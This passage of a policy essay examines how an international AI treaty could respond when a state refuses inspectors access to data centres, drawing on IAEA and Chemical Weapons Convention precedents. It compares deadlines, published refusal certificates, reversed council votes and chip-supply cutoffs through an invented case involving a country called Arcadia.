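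The definition of refusal has to include partial or indirect refusals, such as admitting inspectors but withholding the computer logs, or rejecting every inspector the inspection body proposes. The state also has to be responsible for refusals by its companies. Otherwise a government could say it had no legal power to intervene. Before the treaty took effect, states would need to pass laws requiring companies to admit inspectors.

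Under such a rule, a rival could ask to see any site in the hope of learning its secrets, and the host would be in breach if it refused. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar worry. Under its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. If the Executive Council of the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), later concludes that the requesting party abused this right, it considers whether that party should bear some of the cost.

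An AI treaty could likewise count a refusal as a breach only if the inspectorate had recorded a specific reason for its request, such as a power draw that does not match the declared work. But the suspected state would then learn what had made the inspectors suspicious.

### A deadline and a freeze

The IAEA Statute sets no deadline for the Board to report non-compliance, and the Board took 15 months to report its 2025 finding on Iran. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines in hours. Under its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, the talks end after 72 hours, and the state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its landing.

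Because a state could use those days to remove evidence, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the site and may inspect departing vehicles. These rules would have covered the rear exit at Falluja in 1991, but they would not be enough at a data centre, where evidence can be sent out over a network. An AI treaty would need a freeze that starts when an inspection is requested. The operator would have to keep all logs, leave the software that controls the chips unchanged and keep recording power use and network traffic. Breaking the freeze would count as refusing access.

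A short deadline could turn misunderstandings into crises. Most anomalies that IAEA staff notice have ordinary causes, and officials settle them quietly. That is a good reason to discuss doubts before making a formal request, and to keep the first consequence of missing the deadline mild. But without a deadline, talks can go on as long as the state likes. North Korea prolonged talks about access this way until Blix made a formal request.

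### Accepted reasons and substitute access

The model safeguards agreement allows limits on access in unusual circumstances but does not list those circumstances. In February 2026 Iran called normal safeguards impracticable and proposed nothing in their place. An AI treaty could list the accepted reasons for limiting access, such as danger to life, military secrets, trade secrets and users' personal data. A state that relied on one of these reasons would have to offer a substitute before the same deadline, or its answer would count as a refusal.

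The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a system, called managed access. A state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, let inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to inspect, or admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion some other way.

Data centres allow several substitutes for full access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests letting inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals for AI agreements, lists other methods. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic from outside the chips, or rerun a declared workload to check the operator's account of it.

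Military sites are harder to inspect, because an inspection could expose unrelated secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites. Armed forces that depend on AI would probably resist this.

Listing exceptions in a treaty also encourages governments to add their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to permit challenge inspections, but under the U.S. Code, the President may deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. Using this power to block a challenge inspection would still breach the convention, because international law does not accept domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. An AI treaty could require each party to show that its law contains no such power, but Congress might then refuse to approve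 the treaty.

### A published record of the refusal

If a state misses the deadline for granting access, the inspectorate's head should have to publish a certificate stating what the inspectors asked to see, when and why, and what the state offered. The certificate would not judge whether the state had complied. ElBaradei's choice of "breach" over "non-compliance" contributed to years of argument about Iran, and a statement of facts alone would give governments less to argue about. Publication has to be mandatory because, at the IAEA, the Director General largely decides what the Board hears.

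After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's inspectors must assess how much access the state gave, and the Director-General sends their report to every party. Findlay wants the IAEA to be more open too. He recommends publishing its annual safeguards report and says confidentiality should not be "a sacred cow".

Publicizing a refusal makes a quiet settlement harder and can reveal information a state has good reason to hide. Iran, for example, had grounds to fear that its enemies would learn where its uranium was. The public certificate could record the refusal but leave out exact locations and technical data.

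Officials may also hesitate to embarrass a government that pays for their work. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its head told staff that operations would pause in December. One large payer can evidently stop an inspectorate's work without casting a vote, whatever its reason for not paying. An AI inspectorate could reduce that risk by charging a fee for every registered chip, though governments would still have to make companies pay.

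### A vote to stop the penalty

Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran because the Security Council had to vote to keep them lifted. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state under inspection may take part in the vote.

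An AI treaty could apply the same rule to the penalty, which would start on a fixed day unless three quarters of the council voted against it. An abstention counts for neither side on the IAEA Board, but under this rule a government that abstained to avoid taking sides would help the penalty go ahead.

The drawback is that whoever signs the certificate gains a great deal of power. If the certificate were wrong, the state would need an overwhelming majority to undo its effects. The certificate should therefore cover only a fact that others can easily check, such as whether inspectors were inside by noon. A small panel of judges could review that within days.

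A reversed vote also cannot make governments apply the penalty. Russia and China deny that snapback happened, and their ordinary vetoes ended the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. An AI treaty would need to apply the reversed vote to monitoring as well as to the penalty.

### Penalties the body controls

The IAEA's own penalties do little to a state that no longer needs its help. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, as it did to Syria. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still held and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve open questions about its earlier declaration. Syria did none of these.

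The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), a decision by the conference of all members, took away Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office. It also condemned Syria's failure to give access to the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks. According to the Oman Observer, 87 states voted in favour, 15 against and 34 abstained. Russia and China voted against it but had no veto. Newsday (2026) describes the decision as the first such sanction against any member.

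The suspension did little harm to Assad's government, and inspectors gained access to the undeclared sites only after his fall. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets in Syria. The conference had authorised the council in November 2025 to restore Syria's rights (OPCW, 2025), and the council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Like the IAEA's open file on the reactor, the suspension did not make an unwilling government cooperate, though it gave a willing one something to regain.

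An AI body could threaten to cut off something more valuable, the supply of advanced AI chips, because few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They conclude that governments could track every new AI chip and, in the worst case, halt production. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

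The body would not own the chip factories, so the supplier countries would have to pass laws in advance forbidding chip exports to any country with an unresolved refusal of access. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its own territory, so Taiwan would need a special status, like the one under which it joined the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

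Losing supply would also hurt a country slowly, because the chips it already has keep working for years. China already faces American limits on the chips it can buy and is building its own industry, so it has less to lose over time. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and several of the supplier countries depend on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to cut it off for refusing inspectors access to a data centre. Cutting off supply would work best against countries that want to build powerful AI but cannot make the chips.

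Licences built into chips could restrict the use of hardware that a state already has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs in which chips need periodic cryptographic authorisation and stop working when their allowance runs out. The paper calls hardware-based enforcement largely theoretical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking such licences when an actor exceeds limits on computing power.

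Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include kill switches. MIRI's commentary on its draft mentions a mutual version that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large chip clusters. This is one of the few penalties that would weigh equally on both countries. But hackers might find the switch, and the same chips might be running hospitals and banks. A licence that expires is safer because it gives everyone time to prepare, though neither government is likely to accept foreign control of chips that its armed forces use.

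### Suspending duties in return

General treaty law provides one remedy that a Security Council veto cannot block. If one party commits a material breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the others suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the party in breach. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any other party may suspend its own duties toward all the others. An AI treaty could well fit this last case, since one country's secret training run could make it dangerous for the others to keep restraining themselves.

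The United States responded this way when Russia stopped New START inspections. For AI, though, full suspension could cause the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. If the United States shut out inspectors and China resumed forbidden training in reply, both countries and every smaller party would be less safe. A state that wanted to leave could also use a minor refusal as a pretext. Treaty law normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

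The treaty could replace this default with a limited response. If one state closed a data centre to inspectors, another could close a comparable one or stop sharing the same kind of data until the first centre reopened. The limits on training would stay in force, but inspectors would see less with each step.

MIRI's draft allows far more, since its Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, as a last resort. The party needs credible evidence of such work, so a refusal alone should not be enough, but a frightened government might treat it as evidence.

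The nuclear record gives little reason to expect force to restore access, since the 2025 attacks on Iran stopped inspections there. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. No state requested one in the convention's first 24 years, although member states repeatedly asked the inspectorate to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). Governments may avoid requesting one because the request is an accusation. An AI treaty could make some short-notice visits routine and choose the sites by lot, so that a visit would not be an accusation.

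### Leaving the treaty

North Korea answered a demand for access by announcing that it would leave the NPT. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

The exit clause should also state that notice of withdrawal does not end a pending case, and that penalties continue until inspectors have made their visit. Under treaty law, leaving a treaty does not normally cancel duties that arose under it earlier. A government determined to leave might ignore those duties, but it could not ignore penalties that other countries apply, because exporters can withhold chips from a non-member as easily as from a member. However, cautious governments may see the clause as a trap and stay out.

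### One refusal under four rules

Suppose an AI treaty has a council of 35 states that meets every three months, and Arcadia, an invented country, is a party. Inspectors notice that an Arcadian data centre uses far more power than its declared work needs. At noon on 1 March they ask to enter within 48 hours. Arcadia replies that the site belongs to its defence ministry and offers no substitute for access. The deadline passes at noon on 3 March.

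Under a copy of Article XII.C, the refusal has no consequence that day. The inspectors report to their director, who spends the spring in talks with Arcadia and goes to the council in June. The council calls for access and waits. In September a majority finds Arcadia in non-compliance, but the council can still delay reporting it to the Security Council. Once it does, any penalty needs nine votes and no veto. If Arcadia is a permanent member or is allied with one, the case probably ends there.

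A rule modelled on paragraph 19 shortens the argument in the treaty's council. In June its members need to agree only that the inspectors cannot verify that Arcadia is keeping its promises, without deciding what is in the building. They must still give Arcadia every reasonable opportunity to reassure them, and they "may" report it but don't have to. They could report Arcadia in June, three months sooner, but the report would still go to the Security Council.

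With a reversed vote, the director publishes a certificate of refusal on 3 March. Fourteen days later, under the treaty, Arcadia loses its vote and its permission to start large training runs, unless 27 of the other 34 council members vote against the penalty by 17 March. Arcadia's government can still ignore the penalty and start the training runs, but that would give the other parties a second and clearer breach to act on.

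Automatically cutting off supply is faster still. The director's certificate cancels Arcadia's import permits at noon on 3 March, under laws that the supplier countries passed when they joined. Customs officers then hold the next shipment of chips without a council meeting. The data centre keeps running on the chips it has, but if those chips need a new licence every 30 days, the last of them stops by 2 April.

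| Rule | Who decides | First loss for Arcadia | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Article XII.C | Council majority, then the Security Council | After September, if ever | One veto |
| Paragraph 19 rule | The same bodies, on an easier question | After June, if ever | One veto |
| Reversed vote | Director, unless the council objects | 17 March | 27 council votes, or admitting the inspectors |
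| Automatic loss of supply | Director, with customs officers applying the ban | 3 March | Admitting the inspectors, or a ruling that the certificate is wrong |

The two faster rules depend on governments carrying them out. If Arcadia were the United States, the supplier countries would have to enforce the ban against their main ally, and American officials would have to enforce it against their own country.

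### The case against automatic penalties

Findlay holds that the nuclear process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic", because no two cases have been alike and the agency needs room to improvise. In Iran's case since 2025, for example, an automatic rule could have treated a state that others had just bombed like one that had simply refused inspectors. A list of accepted reasons for refusing access helps only if its drafters think of the right ones. Letting the council stop a penalty leaves some room for the cases they miss, though a three-quarters majority is a high bar.

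Harsh penalties may also keep states from joining. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model inspection agreement, and inspections of data centres are a similarly long-term goal. A strict treaty without the leading AI states would achieve less than a mild one that included them. One answer is to make non-members worse off. Under MIRI's draft, members can keep using their chips as long as inspectors can check them, and the coalition restricts chip sales to outsiders. But this threat only persuades countries that need to buy chips.

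The evidence that penalties drive members out is mixed. North Korea left the IAEA three days after the Board suspended most of its technical assistance, while Syria stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after losing its voting rights. There is better evidence that penalties reduce voluntary access. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily, and it stopped the day after the Board voted in 2006 to report it to the Security Council. AI companies now let government institutes test models that no law obliges them to share, and they would probably share less if refusing could lead to a penalty.

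A treaty can limit that damage by penalizing states only for refusing access that it makes compulsory. Refusing a voluntary visit would then have no consequences, as it had none for South Korea in 2002 and 2003, so the treaty would have to make access to the most important sites compulsory.

The objections are strongest against heavy penalties that start at once. Publishing the refusal and withholding approval for new training runs are mild and reversible enough to be automatic. A cut in chip supplies should come later and leave the council time to stop it. None of these measures would compel the United States or China if either were willing to accept the consequences. Each would have to rely mainly on what it could withhold from the other, so a treaty between them would need to give both governments something of comparable value to withhold before either had a reason to refuse an inspection.
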